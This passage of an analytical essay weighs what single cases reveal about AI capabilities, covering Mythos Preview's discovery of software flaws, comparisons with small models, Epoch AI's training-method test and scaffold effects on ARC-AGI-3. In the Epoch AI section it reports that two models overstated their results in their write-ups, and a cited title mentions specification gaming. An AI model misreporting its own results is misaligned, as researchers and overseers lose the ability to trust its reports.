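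This case is therefore good evidence about iteration but weak evidence about model generations. An older model with the same platform and six billion tokens might have finished more slowly or stalled at some of the hardest intermediate theorems. Testing an older model this way would answer the second of the three questions. Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

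### Software vulnerabilities

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave access only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers. The model had found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic was mainly concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks, which *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls a "step-change" over earlier frontier models.

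The security company AISLE then tested whether much smaller open models could detect the published flaws. According to its report, quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, all eight models detected the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. One had only 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens. A model with 5.1 billion active parameters recovered the main reasoning behind the OpenBSD flaw. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort concludes that the advantage lies in the system around the model, not the model itself.

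But the small models had much more help. AISLE isolated the relevant code before showing it to them, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that they received a description of the kind of flaw to look for and other hints. Mythos Preview had to work out where to look in whole projects, which is a different task from recognising a flaw in a short extract.

False alarms are a further problem. A reader of the post on small models counted AISLE's results and found that the models caught the flaw in all 18 tests that contained one, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 that did not. Because half the tests contained a flaw, 60% of the alarms were right. If only one function in 1,000 contained a flaw, a model with the same error rates would raise about 666 false alarms for each correct one.

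This matters for Fort's argument that many cheap models can replace one strong model. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* quotes him comparing them to "a thousand adequate detectives". The comparison amounts to statement 3, and it depends on software or people who can reject the false alarms with little effort.

Other models have done worse when tested without hints. In an experiment by the security company Semgrep, cited in a discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, even frontier models failed to find the flaws under conditions like those of Mythos Preview. AISLE's follow-up test rediscovered the simpler FreeBSD flaw but not the more complex OpenBSD one. These results weaken the claim that small models match Mythos Preview, though they do not rule out success with a much larger budget.

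AISLE tested whether models could recognise flaws, while Anthropic claimed a step-change in building complete attacks. The Decoder notes that the attempts to match Mythos Preview with public models leave open whether it still leads in building such attacks. The UK tests on simulated company networks, where several models had the same token limit, are better evidence for that lead than Mythos Preview's list of discoveries.

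### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a method that improves language model training as much as one that human researchers had recently found. The models had not seen the human method, and they spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

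The overstatement may help explain the failure. When a model searches for a proof in Lean, Lean immediately shows whether each step is valid, but testing a new training method gives only a noisy measurement, and an idea that helps in a small experiment may do nothing in a larger one. A model that mistakes chance improvements for real ones will spend more money on the wrong ideas.

Two newer models did better in Epoch AI's test without fully solving it, but they already had information about the human method, so their lead isn't evidence of greater inventiveness. The test also doesn't show how either original model's results change with spending, so it is unclear whether ten times the money would have brought GPT-5.6 Sol from 15% to 20% or to 80%.

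Other work on AI research suggests the same. Prime Intellect gave several recent models a research task without internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method. In CRUX, a Princeton project that MINT Research describes, researchers graded agents' attempts at questions from the researchers' own unpublished work. The agents handled the engineering, but the researchers rejected the resulting papers. A second model in a different scaffold failed in similar ways.

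Where progress is easy to measure, newer models have made more original contributions. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports on a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Each solution ran 200 times to average out chance. Claude Fable introduced new ideas, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, such as the length of training. This suggests that the failures in Epoch AI's test happened because money buys much less when a model cannot tell which of its ideas are good, rather than because such models cannot have new ideas about training.

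### What one case can settle

A success shows that a particular model, with a particular scaffold and budget, can do the task. That is enough for some purposes. For example, a company that maintains an operating system needs to know that AI can find a 27-year-old flaw in it, whatever made that possible.

A failure tells us less about a model's ability than a success does, because the test setup may have caused it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The model had not changed, so the leaderboard had not shown the limit of its ability.

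A single success also can't show how much two models differ. Suppose an older model could fully solve 1% of OpenAI's 4,000 problems, and the model OpenAI used could solve about 6%. The older model would still produce 40 solutions, and a reader who saw only one of them could not tell which model had found it. Readers could see the difference only if both models tried the whole list and their developers reported the failures.

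To find out why a model succeeded, a tester would have to change one thing at a time by running the older model in the new scaffold, the newer model in the old one, and both at several budgets. The ARC-AGI-3 results come closest to this, and there both the model and the scaffold mattered. For the Poincaré result and the Fermat proof, the public evidence covers only the successful combination, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from a better model, a better scaffold or a larger budget.
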